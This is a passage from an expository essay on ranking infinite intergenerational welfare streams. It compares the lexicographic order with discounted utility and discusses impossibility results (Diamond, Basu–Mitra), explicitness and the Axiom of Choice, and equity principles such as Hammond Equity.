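On streams of 0s and 1s, d is always 1 and M is at most 1, so every discount factor below 1/2 reproduces the whole lexicographic order. At exactly 1/2 the agreement fails, because (0, 1, 1, ...) has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, the same as (1, 0, 0, ...). This tie is the binary version of 0.999... = 1. Above 1/2, the second stream, (0, 1, 1, ...), has the higher value.

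Ordinary annual discount rates imply factors close to 1/2 per generation. Lauwers compares rates of 1.4% and 2.7% a year. For an investment to be worthwhile, each dollar invested today must return about 16 dollars in 200 years at the lower rate and about 206 at the higher rate. If a generation lasts 30 years, these rates correspond to factors of about 0.66 and 0.45 per generation. A planner who used the higher rate to compare streams with only two welfare levels would rank every pair exactly as the lexicographic order does.

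At a discount rate of 1.4%, the planner would sometimes favor later generations. Reducing generation 1's utility from 1 to 0 so that generations 2 and 3 rise from 0 to 1 is worthwhile if δ + δ² > 1, which requires a discount factor δ above about 0.618. The factor here is 0.66, so two later beneficiaries are enough.

As the welfare scale gets finer, a discounted sum needs a smaller discount factor to agree with the lexicographic order. If Y is finite, let g be the smallest gap between two levels and R the distance from the lowest level to the highest. The first difference between two sequences is at least g and later ones are at most R, so every positive discount factor below g/(g + R) reproduces the whole order.

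| Welfare levels | Factor per generation must be below | Annual rate must be above (30-year generations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 2.3% |
| 0, 1, 2, ..., 10 | 1/11 | 8.3% |
| 0, 1, 2, ..., 100 | 1/101 | 16.6% |
| every number from 0 to 1 | no factor works | no rate works |

No discounted sum reproduces the order if Y is infinite, even if we first convert each welfare level y into a number u(y) that rises with y. If the values u(y) are bounded, some of them are arbitrarily close together, so a fixed gain for generation 2 outweighs a small enough loss for generation 1. If they are unbounded, a large enough gain for generation 2 outweighs any fixed loss for generation 1.

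The nested slots still work when Y is countably infinite because their widths can vary with generation 1's welfare level. The discounted sum satisfies D(x) = x₁ + δD(x₂, x₃, ...), and the slot construction satisfies W(x) = s(x₁) + w(x₁)W(x₂, x₃, ...), so the slot width w(x₁) takes the place of the discount factor δ. If another level lies just above x₁, w(x₁) is small enough to fit the entire future into the gap between them, whereas δ is constant and can't be adjusted to the size of each gap.

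### Small changes that reverse the ranking

Tjalling Koopmans showed which conditions lead to discounted utility. As Lauwers presents the result, if a social welfare order on bounded streams satisfies five conditions, it must rank the streams by a discounted sum of u(x₁), u(x₂), ..., for some continuous function u that never decreases. The conditions are continuity, independence, a weak form of stationarity, monotonicity (a stream in which no generation has less is at least as good) and sensitivity (in at least one case, changing generation 1's welfare alone makes a stream better or worse).

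The lexicographic order satisfies the last four. Continuity is therefore all that separates it from discounted utility in this theorem.

A ranking is **continuous** if, whenever one stream is strictly better than another, it remains strictly better after any small enough change to either of them. The size of a change here is the largest difference it makes to the welfare of any one generation. The lexicographic order is not continuous. It ranks (0, 1, 1, ...) strictly above (0, 0, 0, ...), but giving generation 1 any positive amount of welfare in the worse stream, however small, reverses the ranking, because generation 1 is then better off in that stream.

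Koopmans defended continuity by arguing that a small change in a prospect should not drastically change its position among all the others. Continuity also matters in practice because nobody can measure welfare exactly. A planner who follows the lexicographic order may leave every later generation at the worst level because of a tiny error in measuring the first generation's welfare.

The example needs only 0, 1 and fractions of the form 1/k, so it also applies when Y is the set of fractions between 0 and 1. In that case the order has a social welfare function but no continuous one. If there are only finitely many welfare levels, a discounted sum with a low enough discount factor represents the order and is continuous. The discontinuity arises because welfare differences can be arbitrarily small, yet the earliest difference always decides the ranking.

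### Diamond's theorem

Giving up continuity might be acceptable if we got equal treatment in return, but the lexicographic order has neither. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied what such conditions imply about impatience, using two notions of closeness. Under the product topology, streams approach a limit if each generation's welfare separately approaches its limit. Under the stricter notion, which we have used so far, the largest gap between a stream and the limit at any generation must shrink to zero.

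Continuity under the first notion is incompatible with strong Pareto and finite anonymity together. Consider the streams (1, 0, 0, 0, ...), (0, 1, 0, 0, ...), (0, 0, 1, 0, ...) and so on. Finite anonymity makes them all equally good. Each generation gets 0 in all but one of these streams, so the streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...). Continuity therefore requires (0, 0, 0, ...) to be at least as good as the first stream, but strong Pareto requires it to be strictly worse.

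This proof fails under the stricter notion because each of these streams stays at distance 1 from (0, 0, 0, ...). Diamond's theorem covers that notion too. If generations can have any welfare level between 0 and 1, no social welfare order satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity together. Lauwers notes that Diamond credits the result to Yaari.

The lexicographic order violates more conditions than this theorem requires. Discounted utility satisfies continuity and strong Pareto and violates only anonymity, whereas the lexicographic order satisfies only strong Pareto. Its advantage is that it requires no discount factor.

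### No number can be both anonymous and Paretian

In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no social welfare function, continuous or not, satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, even if welfare can only be 0 or 1. Diamond's result assumes continuity, and the lexicographic order drops it, but dropping it does not help anyone who wants a social welfare function. According to Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), in *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, impossibility results of this kind mostly concern the tension between Pareto and anonymity.

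The proof again produces too many intervals, but with only two welfare levels, varying the first generation's welfare cannot produce them, so the proof needs another construction. Suppose W is a social welfare function on streams of 0s and 1s that satisfies both conditions. List the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, ..., and assign qₙ to generation n.

1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream that gives 1 to generation n if qₙ < r, and 0 otherwise.
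2. Let z(r) be the same stream with one improvement: the first generation that has 0 in x(r) gets 1 instead. By strong Pareto, W(z(r)) is larger than W(x(r)), so the numbers between them form an interval of positive length.
3. Take any larger number s. We need to show that x(s) is better than z(r). Infinitely many fractions lie between r and s, so infinitely many generations have 1 in x(s) and 0 in x(r).
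4. If the improved generation also has 1 in x(s), then nobody has less in x(s) than in z(r), and infinitely many generations have more. Strong Pareto makes x(s) better.
5. If the improved generation has 0 in x(s), swap its 1 in z(r) with the 0 of some generation whose fraction lies between r and s. By finite anonymity, the new stream is exactly as good as z(r). Now nobody has less in x(s) than in the new stream, and infinitely many generations have more, so x(s) is better than z(r).
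6. The interval for r therefore lies entirely below the interval for s. There are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1, each with its own interval, and they cannot all fit on the number line.

The table shows step 5 for the first ten generations, with r = 0.3, s = 0.45 and one way of listing the fractions.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
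| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 1/6 |
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| z(0.3) after the swap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Strong Pareto cannot compare z(0.3) with x(0.45), because generation 1 does better in z(0.3) and generations 2 and 7 do better in x(0.45). Swapping generations 1 and 2 removes the conflict. That swap would change a stream's rank in the lexicographic order, so the theorem does not rule out the order's social welfare function on 0–1 streams.

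Diamond's theorem for the stricter notion of closeness follows from Basu and Mitra's proof that no social welfare function on these streams is both strongly Paretian and finitely anonymous. Lauwers notes that every continuous and strongly Paretian social welfare order on these streams can be represented by a social welfare function. Such an order therefore cannot also be finitely anonymous.

Weakening Pareto helps only if one weakens it considerably. Dubey and colleagues report that the theorem still holds under the intermediate Pareto principle, which requires a strict preference only when infinitely many generations gain. They then weaken the condition further, requiring a strict preference only when the share of the first n generations that gain comes arbitrarily close to 100% again and again as n increases, though it may fall in between. Even then, no anonymous social welfare function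 satisfies the condition.

Their proof replaces each generation in the argument above with a block of generations. The blocks grow so fast that the nth block contains a fraction 1 − 1/n of all generations up to the end of that block. Improving infinitely many blocks is then enough for the weaker condition to apply.

The result changes if we require a strict preference only when the share of generations that gain eventually stays above some positive level. For domains with finitely many welfare levels, Dubey and colleagues credit Petri (2019) with an explicit formula for an anonymous social welfare function that satisfies this condition. For infinite domains, Petri showed that there is none.

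All these results concern rankings expressed as numbers. They do not rule out an anonymous and strongly Paretian order that no social welfare function represents, such as the one Svensson proved to exist using the Axiom of Choice.

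## What does it mean for a ranking to be explicitly described?

Anyone who has read the definition of the lexicographic order can use it. Svensson proved in *Equity Among Generations* (1980) that an anonymous and strongly Paretian order also exists, but nobody can use that one, because the proof gives no rule. Economists mark the difference by calling only the lexicographic order explicit. The word has at least four meanings:

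- **Rule.** Someone can state the ranking and prove that it ranks every pair, without using the Axiom of Choice.
- **Formula.** A formula in the language of set theory is true of exactly those pairs (x, y) in which x is at least as good as y.
- **Borel.** One can build that set of pairs from very simple sets by countably many operations.
- **Procedure.** A method that reads two streams entry by entry always stops with the right answer.

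The last three run from weak to strong. Any ranking that such a procedure decides is Borel, and every Borel ranking has a formula.

### Rules and formulas

The Axiom of Choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function selects one member from each. It is needed only when no rule specifies which member to select. Bertrand Russell illustrated this with infinitely many pairs of shoes and infinitely many pairs of socks. The rule "take the left shoe" selects one shoe from every pair, but the two socks in a pair are alike, so no such rule works for them.

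The lexicographic order compares two different streams at the first generation where they differ, and this description identifies that generation uniquely. No other selection is needed, so the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, the standard axioms of set theory without Choice, suffice to prove that the order is complete and transitive.

Economists often write "constructive" for this sense of explicit, and they apply it strictly. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) give the benchmarks in a list weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and a stream's number is the sum of the weights of the benchmarks it matches or beats. An existence proof would need only that some list of the benchmarks exists, but they also cite a theorem of Sierpiński's that a stated rule can list all finite sequences of fractions, so that the formula uses a definite list.

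Zame defines precisely what it means for a formula to describe a ranking. The formula may refer to one fixed real number and to some ordinals, the finite and infinite numbers that mark positions in well-ordered lists. The real number allows for rules such as discounted utility, whose formula must mention the discount factor. The formula for the lexicographic order needs no such number, because it only compares two sequences at the first place they differ.

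### Building the order from simple sets

A simple set of streams limits the welfare of a single generation, such as the set of all streams in which generation 3 has more than 1/2. Intersecting finitely many simple sets, and then taking unions of these intersections, gives the open sets. The **Borel** sets are those one can reach from the open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions, as Miller (1979) explains in *On the Length of Borel Hierarchies*. The same definition works for sets of pairs of streams.

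Let P be the set of pairs (x, y) in which x is strictly better than y in the lexicographic order. We can sort these pairs by the first generation at which the streams differ:

P = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃ ∪ ..., where Pₙ = {(x, y) : x₁ = y₁, ..., xₙ₋₁ = yₙ₋₁ and xₙ > yₙ}

There are only countably many pieces, so P is Borel if each piece is.

1. If xₙ > yₙ, some fraction q lies between them. The pairs with xₙ > yₙ are therefore the union, over all fractions q, of the pairs with xₙ > q and yₙ < q. There are countably many fractions, so this set is Borel.
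2. The pairs with xₖ = yₖ are those in which neither level exceeds the other. This set is the complement of a union of two sets from step 1.
3. Pₙ is the overlap of n sets of these kinds, and an overlap is the complement of a union of complements.

The relation "at least as good as" is "better than" plus the pairs of identical streams, which form the intersection, over all k, of the sets of pairs (x, y) with xₖ = yₖ.

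P is also a very simple Borel set, since both P and its complement are countable unions of closed sets. If welfare comes in whole numbers, P is even open, because the entries up to the first difference determine the ranking, whatever comes later. For 0–1 streams, *Linear orders* (2017) notes that the lexicographic order generates the product topology. If welfare can be any number between 0 and 1, P is not open, because when two streams first differ at generation 2, a tiny change to generation 1's welfare can reverse their ranking.

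Borel sets always have a well-defined probability. The earlier calculations of how soon the lexicographic order settles a comparison between random streams relied on this. Zame proved that the set of pairs defining an anonymous and strongly Paretian order never has a well-defined probability, so no such order is Borel, although the lexicographic order is.

### Every Borel order is lexicographic in some code

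Harrington, Marker and Shelah (1988) proved in *Borel orderings* that every complete Borel ranking with no ties between different items can be represented by a lexicographic order. Each item can be given a 0–1 sequence so that the better item always has the lexicographically higher sequence. The sequences have a countable length, but they may continue past the usual positions 1, 2, 3, ....

The lexicographic order on streams of welfare levels between 0 and 1 shows why the extra length matters. A stream's code lists all the binary digits of generation 1's welfare, then all those of generation 2's, and so on, making an endless list of endless lists. Some numbers have two binary forms, such as 0.1000... and 0.0111..., so the code uses a fixed rule to choose between them. Any two different codes still have a first place where they differ, and comparing them there gives the same ranking as comparing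 the streams. No code of ordinary length would work, because dividing its digits by 3, 9, 27 and so on and adding the results would give a social welfare function representing this ranking, and none exists on this domain.

*Borel Order Dimension* (2024) restates the theorem for "thin" rankings, a class that includes complete rankings with ties. For example, a ranking by the lowest welfare level can use the binary digits of that level as each stream's code. Every complete Borel ranking therefore compares two streams by the first difference between their codes. The lexicographic order is unusual only because its code lists the generations' welfare levels in order of date.

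### A procedure that always ends

If welfare levels are whole numbers, comparing two streams entry by entry from the beginning will eventually find any difference, but it can never confirm that the streams are equal. Even having a formula for each stream does not always help. For any computer program, we can define a stream in which generation n has welfare 1 if the program stops at exactly step n and 0 otherwise. Each entry can be computed by running the program for n steps. But this stream equals (0, 0, 0, ...) only if the program never stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs stop.

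A planner comparing two streams might not care about ties and ask only for one that is at least as good as the other. No procedure can always provide this either, whatever strongly Paretian ranking the planner uses. If the procedure is given two copies of the same stream, it must stop after reading the first m generations, for some m, and name one copy as at least as good. If the welfare of generation m + 1 is then raised in the other copy, the procedure reads the same entries and gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

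This makes the procedure sense too strict to be useful, since it also excludes discounted utility. A weaker version requires only that a reader can confirm every strict preference in finitely many steps. The lexicographic order meets this requirement when welfare levels are whole numbers. No ranking that is both strongly Paretian and anonymous meets it, even an incomplete one. Strong Pareto makes (1, 0, 0, ...) better than (0, 0, 0, ...). If a reader could confirm this from the first m generations, the same entries would confirm that (1, 0, 0, ...) is better than the stream whose only 1 is at generation m + 1, but anonymity makes those two streams equally good.

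The lexicographic order fails this weaker test if welfare levels are real numbers that the reader inspects digit by digit. If both streams give generation 1 exactly 1/2, the reader never finishes comparing 0.5000... with 0.5000... and so never gets to generation 2.

Some mathematicians would object to the completeness proof because it assumes that two streams either differ somewhere or are identical. This assumption relies on the law of the excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. As Lauwers (2009) explains in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, constructive mathematics rejects this law. The literature on ranking streams does not reject it.

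### How Svensson's order is built

Svensson starts from the rearrangement rule, which ranks x above y when some finite rearrangement of x is a Pareto improvement on y. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2005), in *Ordering infinite utility streams*, call this the Suppes grading principle. It is incomplete, but it has a stated rule and a formula. The set of pairs it ranks is also Borel, because there are only countably many finite rearrangements and the pairs that satisfy the condition for each one form a Borel set.

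If each welfare level is a random number between 0 and 1, the grading principle leaves a pair of sequences x and y unranked with probability 1. The probability that x has at least as much welfare as y in every generation is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × ... = 0, and Zame points out that allowing countably many rearrangements does not raise it above 0.

The next step is to fill the gaps with **Szpilrajn's extension lemma**, which states that every partial ranking has a complete extension. In the version of Greinecker and Nielsen, the construction goes as follows:

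1. Put streams in the same group if they are finite rearrangements of each other. Streams in the same group tie.
2. Rank group A above group B if the grading principle ranks the members of A above those of B.
3. Take two groups A and B that are still unranked, and put A above B. Transitivity then requires every group at or above A to rank above every group at or below B. This never contradicts an earlier ranking, because a contradiction would mean that B already ranked above A.
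4. Repeat until no two groups are unranked.

Step 4 uses the Axiom of Choice. There are uncountably many groups, so going through the pairs one by one would never reach them all. Mathematicians complete the argument with Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom.

The grading principle doesn't rank (3, 0, 0, ...) against (1, 1, 0, ...). If we put the first on top, transitivity also puts (0, 4, 0, ...) above (1, 1, 0, ...). But step 3 works just as well with A and B exchanged, so other extensions put (1, 1, 0, ...) on top. The lemma guarantees that both kinds of extension exist, but the proof doesn't describe one particular order, so how "Svensson's order" ranks this pair is not determined.

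The ethical principles do not help either. Bossert and colleagues report that a social welfare order is strongly Paretian and finitely anonymous if and only if it extends the grading principle. When the grading principle does not rank a pair, the two axioms allow either ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen's finished order strictly ranks a random pair with probability 1, so almost all of its rankings come from step 4 and almost none from Pareto or anonymity. Their result also corrects Zame's claim that an anonymous ranking must leave almost all pairs without a strict preference. They found that the error does not affect his theorems about explicitness.

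Dubey and colleagues conclude that policymakers cannot use such an order. Lauwers recalls that Hermann Weyl compared a proof like this to announcing that a treasure exists without saying where it is.

Planners arguably never compare uncountably many policies. If they have a finite menu, or even an infinite list of streams, they can carry out steps 3 and 4 without Choice, for instance by putting whichever stream comes earlier in the list on top. The resulting ranking is consistent, but listing the same policies in a different order could reverse it, so it would reflect the order of the list rather than a view about justice between generations.

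No method, Szpilrajn's or any other, can extend every explicit partial ranking to an explicit complete one. *When a partial Borel order is linearizable* contains a counterexample that is nearly the lexicographic order backwards. It compares two 0–1 streams at the last generation where they differ, and leaves them unranked if there is no last one. This partial ranking is Borel, but no complete Borel ranking extends it.

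### Letting an ultrafilter decide

Another construction compares the utilitarian totals of two streams up to some horizon n, then lets n grow. Often one stream is ahead from some horizon onwards, but the lead can also alternate forever, as it does for x = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) and y = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...).

| Horizon | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of x | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
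| Total of y | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Stream x is ahead at every odd horizon and y at every even one. To break such deadlocks we need to decide which sets of horizons count as large. A **free ultrafilter** is a collection of "large" sets that meets four conditions:

- The overlap of two large sets is large.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- Of any set and its complement, exactly one is large.
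- No finite set is large.

Now let x be at least as good as y if the set of horizons at which x's total is at least as high as y's is large. Lauwers shows that this ranking is complete, strongly Paretian and finitely anonymous. It is complete because of the third condition. It satisfies strong Pareto because a gain to one generation raises the total at all but finitely many horizons, and anonymity because a finite rearrangement changes the total at only finitely many. Comparing the first n generations by leximin instead of by total gives a complete version of leximin in the same way.

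In the example, x is better if the odd numbers are large and y is better if the even numbers are. The four conditions don't determine which set is large. We could stipulate that the odd numbers are, but we would then have to choose between 1, 5, 9, ... and 3, 7, 11, ..., and make similar choices for uncountably many other ways of splitting the horizons. The axiom of choice guarantees that a free ultrafilter exists, but nobody can specify one. Without the fourth condition, we could easily specify an ultrafilter by calling a set large if it contains the number 7, but the ranking would then compare totals for the first seven generations and ignore everyone else.

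### Dependent Choice and Solovay's models

Much ordinary mathematics depends on some form of choice, so the usual compromise is to allow the **Axiom of Dependent Choice**. It states that if every member of a nonempty set is related to at least one member of the set, then there is an endless sequence in which each term is related to the next. For example, if every stream in such a set has a better one in the set, Dependent Choice gives an endless sequence of streams from the set, each better than the one before. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms alone guarantee such sequences of any finite length, but not always an endless one.

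Dependent Choice permits an infinite sequence of choices, each depending on the one before. The full Axiom of Choice permits any number of choices at once, and Szpilrajn's lemma needs that here. Lauwers notes that constructive mathematicians generally accept Dependent Choice, and Zame notes that economists almost never need anything stronger.

To show that Dependent Choice is not enough to prove something, one describes a model, a mathematical world in which the weaker axioms hold and the statement is false. Lobachevsky's geometry does this for Euclid's parallel postulate, which fails there although Euclid's other postulates hold. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed two models of set theory that do the same job for explicitness:

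- In one, the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and Dependent Choice hold, and every set of real numbers is measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined length or probability.
- In the other, the full Axiom of Choice holds, so there are non-measurable sets, but no formula of the kind Zame allows defines one.

The lexicographic order is complete and strongly Paretian in both models, since the proof needs neither Dependent Choice nor full Choice. Zame proved that an anonymous and strongly Paretian order would yield a non-measurable set. So no such order exists in the model with Dependent Choice, and no formula defines one in the model with full Choice.

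Zame concluded that, for any given formula, nobody can prove from the standard axioms with Choice that it defines such an order. He could not have shown that no formula ever defines one, because in a universe of sets that Kurt Gödel described in 1938, a formula puts all streams into a single well-ordered list. Szpilrajn's construction can follow that list, as the planner above followed a list of policies, to produce a definable order with all the desired properties. But the same formula fails in Solovay's second model, and the standard axioms do not settle which kind of universe is the real one, so someone who adopted the formula as a rule for climate policy could not know whether it ranked every pair.

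Solovay's models depend on the assumption that a consistent theory can include an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. Greinecker and Nielsen report that Saharon Shelah showed this assumption to be unavoidable if all sets are to be measurable. He also showed that it is unnecessary if all sets need only have the Baire property, which means that each differs from an open set by a topologically negligible amount. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2020) proves that an anonymous and strongly Paretian order would produce a set without the Baire property. So the conclusion that Dependent Choice is not enough to prove that such an order exists does not rest on inaccessible cardinals.

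### The Fleurbaey–Michel conjecture

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel anticipated these results in *Intertemporal equity and the extension of the Ramsey criterion* (2003), where they used filters and ultrafilters to construct rankings. They conjectured that no social welfare order satisfying finite anonymity and weak Pareto has an explicit description. By "explicit" they meant "avoiding the axiom of choice or similar contrivances", which is the rule sense.

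Whether the conjecture holds depends on the utility domain, because weak Pareto is easy to satisfy on some domains. If welfare can only be 0 or 1, the trivial ranking described earlier, which puts (1, 1, 1, ...) on top and ties all other streams, is explicit and meets both conditions. If the levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, ranking streams by their lowest level also works. Some generation in x has x's lowest level, and if every generation has less in y, that generation does too, so y's lowest level is lower.

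Ram Sewak Dubey showed in *Fleurbaey-Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order* that an explicit order of this kind exists exactly when the domain contains no set of welfare levels ordered like the integers, with no lowest or highest level. The interval from 0 to 1 contains such a set, for example ..., 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, .... The conjecture is therefore true on that interval, which is the domain Fleurbaey and Michel's readers would have had in mind. Under strong Pareto, Zame and Lauwers proved that no explicit order exists on any domain with at least two welfare levels.

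## Which equity principles does it break?

No explicit and complete order can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. The lexicographic order satisfies strong Pareto, so it violates finite anonymity. It also violates several other equity principles, including one that applies only when the first generation would still be the best off after making a sacrifice. Lauwers sorts these principles into two kinds. Procedural equity concerns generations trading places while the welfare levels stay the same. Consequentialist equity concerns changes in those levels, such as a transfer from a rich generation to a poor one.

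### When generations trade places

The lexicographic order never ranks two different streams as equal, so it violates finite anonymity at every stream that is not constant. If two generations in a stream have different utility levels, swapping those levels gives a different stream, and the order ranks higher whichever of the two streams gives the earlier generation more. Among the finite rearrangements of (2, 9, 4, 0, 0, ...), the best is (9, 4, 2, 0, 0, ...). There is no worst, because moving the three positive levels one generation later always gives a worse stream.

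Discounted utility also ranks every such pair strictly, but it lets a larger gain to a later generation make up for the delay. With a discount factor of 1/2, one unit for generation 1 is worth the same as two units for generation 2, so (1, 0, 0, ...) ties with (0, 2, 0, ...). Under the lexicographic order, no gain to generation 2 can make up for a loss to generation 1, so (1, 0, 0, ...) ranks above (0, 1000000, 0, ...).

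**Relative anonymity**, which Goodman and Lederman call Permutation Invariance, requires that rearranging two streams in the same way leave their ranking unchanged. It does not presuppose that (1, 0, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, ...) are equally good, which a defender of the lexicographic order might deny. The plain Pareto ranking satisfies relative anonymity but violates finite anonymity, because it leaves those two streams unranked. The lexicographic order violates both. It ranks (5, 1, 0, ...) above (4, 9, 0, ...), but if generations 1 and 2 trade places in both streams, it ranks the first stream, now (1, 5, 0, ...), below the second, now (9, 4, 0, ...).

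For a social welfare order, which is complete and transitive, relative anonymity and finite anonymity are equivalent as long as we consider only finite rearrangements. Suppose the order satisfies relative anonymity, and let y be the stream x with two generations swapped. As in the earlier example of Ann and Bob, making the same swap in both streams turns x into y and y into x, so a complete order must tie them. Any finite rearrangement is a series of swaps, so finite anonymity follows by transitivity. Conversely, if every stream ties with its finite rearrangements, then by transitivity, rearranging x and y cannot change their ranking.

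Goodman and Lederman's principle also covers infinite rearrangements, and no complete and strongly Paretian ranking satisfies it in that form. They credit this result to the philosopher Amanda Askell. It takes only three streams to see why:

- u = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)
- v = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, ...)
- w = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...)

Swapping generations 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on turns u into v and v into u, so a complete ranking that satisfies the infinite version must tie them. Swapping 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on does the same for v and w. By transitivity u ties with w, but u is strictly better under strong Pareto, because generation 1 has more and nobody has less. Every complete and strongly Paretian ranking, including Svensson's, therefore violates the infinite version, so only the finite version is an objection to the lexicographic order in particular.

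### Transfers between a richer and a poorer generation

Suppose streams x and y differ only at generations i and j, and i is poorer than j in both. If i has more in x than in y and j has less, the gap between them is smaller in x, and **Hammond Equity**, named after the economist Peter Hammond, requires x to be at least as good as y. In symbols, the condition is yⱼ > xⱼ > xᵢ > yᵢ.

The **Pigou–Dalton transfer principle** applies only when the poorer generation gains exactly what the richer one loses, so that yᵢ + yⱼ = xᵢ + xⱼ. The version in Dubey and Laguzzi's *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (2026) then requires x to be strictly better than y.

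In the table below, c stands for everyone else's welfare levels, which can take any values but do not change. Hammond Equity supports the change in every row, and Pigou–Dalton supports it in the first two.

| Before | After | Poorer generation | Change in total | Lexicographic order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, c, ...) | (4, 2, c, ...) | 2 | 0 | worse |
| (1, 5, c, ...) | (2, 4, c, ...) | 1 | 0 | better |
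| (1, 100, c, ...) | (1.01, 2, c, ...) | 1 | −97.99 | better |
| (100, 1, c, ...) | (99, 98, c, ...) | 2 | +96 | worse |

Dubey and Laguzzi explain a stricter version of Hammond Equity, which they call Strong Equity, as a rule about who gets to choose. When two generations disagree about two streams and one of them is worse off than the other in both, the worse-off generation chooses for society. Under the lexicographic order the earlier generation chooses. The order therefore agrees with Strong Equity when the earlier generation is the worse-off one, and breaks it whenever the later generation is.

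Violating Hammond Equity is not a serious fault in itself. A utilitarian would reject the change in the third row too, since generation 2 loses almost everything so that generation 1 can gain 0.01. The fourth row is harder to excuse, because the total nearly doubles and the gap between the generations shrinks from 99 to 1. People who care about totals and people who care about equality would both support that change, but the order rejects it because generation 1 loses one unit.

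Discounted utility can favor a transfer to a later generation if we first convert welfare with a function that rises more slowly at higher levels, such as the square root. After this conversion, generation 1 loses about 0.24 when its welfare falls from 5 to 4, and the poorer generation gains about 0.41 when its welfare rises from 1 to 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the transfer is an improvement if the poorer generation lives at most five generations later. No such conversion changes the lexicographic order. However, Dubey and Laguzzi's coded lexicographic rule satisfies both principles when every set of welfare levels has a lowest member.

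### A sacrifice that benefits everyone later

Hammond Equity and Pigou–Dalton involve two generations at a time. In 2004, Geir Asheim and Bertil Tungodden proposed **Hammond Equity for the Future**, a condition for policies that affect all generations. Suppose generation 1 is better off than all later generations, who share the same level of welfare, and a policy lowers generation 1's welfare and raises everyone else's to a new common level. Under this condition, the policy is an improvement if generation 1 is still better off than the others afterwards.

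If (5, 1, 1, ...) is replaced by (4, 2, 2, ...), the first generation gives up one unit, every later generation doubles its welfare, and the first generation still has twice as much as any other. Under Hammond Equity for the Future, the second stream is better. The lexicographic order ranks the first higher because 5 is more than 4. The order violates the two-generation principles only when the poorer generation comes later, but it violates Hammond Equity for the Future in every case where that principle applies, because the generation that makes the sacrifice always comes first.

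This principle is hard to reject because it follows from Pigou–Dalton and strong Pareto. Moving from (5, 1, 1, ...) to (4, 1.1, 1.1, ...) requires the same sacrifice, but each later generation gains only 0.1. First, generation 1 transfers 0.05 to each of the next 20 generations, which leaves it with 4. Each transfer is an improvement under Pigou–Dalton. Then every later generation is raised to 1.1, which is an improvement under strong Pareto. The same method works for any sacrifice and any gain if the transfer is divided among enough generations. The lexicographic order accepts the Pareto step but rejects every transfer.

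Discounted utility also violates the principle. In the second example, with a discount factor of 0.9, it ranks (5, 1, 1, ...) above (4, 1.1, 1.1, ...), because the later generations' gains total only 0.9 after discounting and generation 1 loses 1. It does rank (4, 2, 2, ...) above (5, 1, 1, ...), because there the gains total 9.

### Dictatorship of the present

Chichilnisky (1995), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, proposed that neither the present nor the future should have a dictatorial role in a ranking. In Lauwers's formulation, a ranking is a **dictatorship of the present** if the following holds for any streams x, y, v and w. If x is better than y, then there is a generation T such that, for every cutoff after T, x remains better when we replace everything after the cutoff with the corresponding part of v in x and of w in y.

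The lexicographic order satisfies this condition. If x is better than y and they first differ at generation n, let T = n. Whatever v and w replace the generations after n, the two streams still agree before n and x still has more at n, so x is still better.

Discounted utility is also a dictatorship of the present, but later generations usually keep their influence for longer. Suppose welfare levels lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Then (1, 0, 0, ...) scores 0.1 higher than (0, 1, 0, ...). Generations after the 44th have a combined weight of about 0.097, so no change to them can reverse the ranking, though a large enough change after the 43rd can. Under the lexicographic order, no change after generation 1 can reverse it.

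A dictatorship of generation 1 is a stronger condition, under which society strictly prefers one stream to another whenever generation 1 does. Ferejohn and Page (1978), in *On the foundations of intertemporal choice*, connected this kind of dictatorship with stationarity. Their theorem, as reported by Bossert and Suzumura, applies to rules that turn any list of generations' preferences over streams into a complete and transitive social ranking. If such a rule satisfies the conditions of Arrow's impossibility theorem and a version of stationarity, generation 1 must be a dictator.

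Ferejohn and Page acknowledged that they had not shown that any such rule exists, and Edward Packel proved in 1980 that none does. Bossert and Suzumura give a short proof of a more general result. There are two outcomes, a and b. Even-numbered generations prefer a for themselves, and odd-numbered ones prefer b. Generation 1 also cares about generation 3, and if its own outcome is the same in two streams, it prefers the one in which generation 3 gets b. Now let

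- p = (a, b, a, b, ...)
- q = (b, a, b, a, ...)
- r = (a, a, b, a, b, ...), which is an a followed by p.

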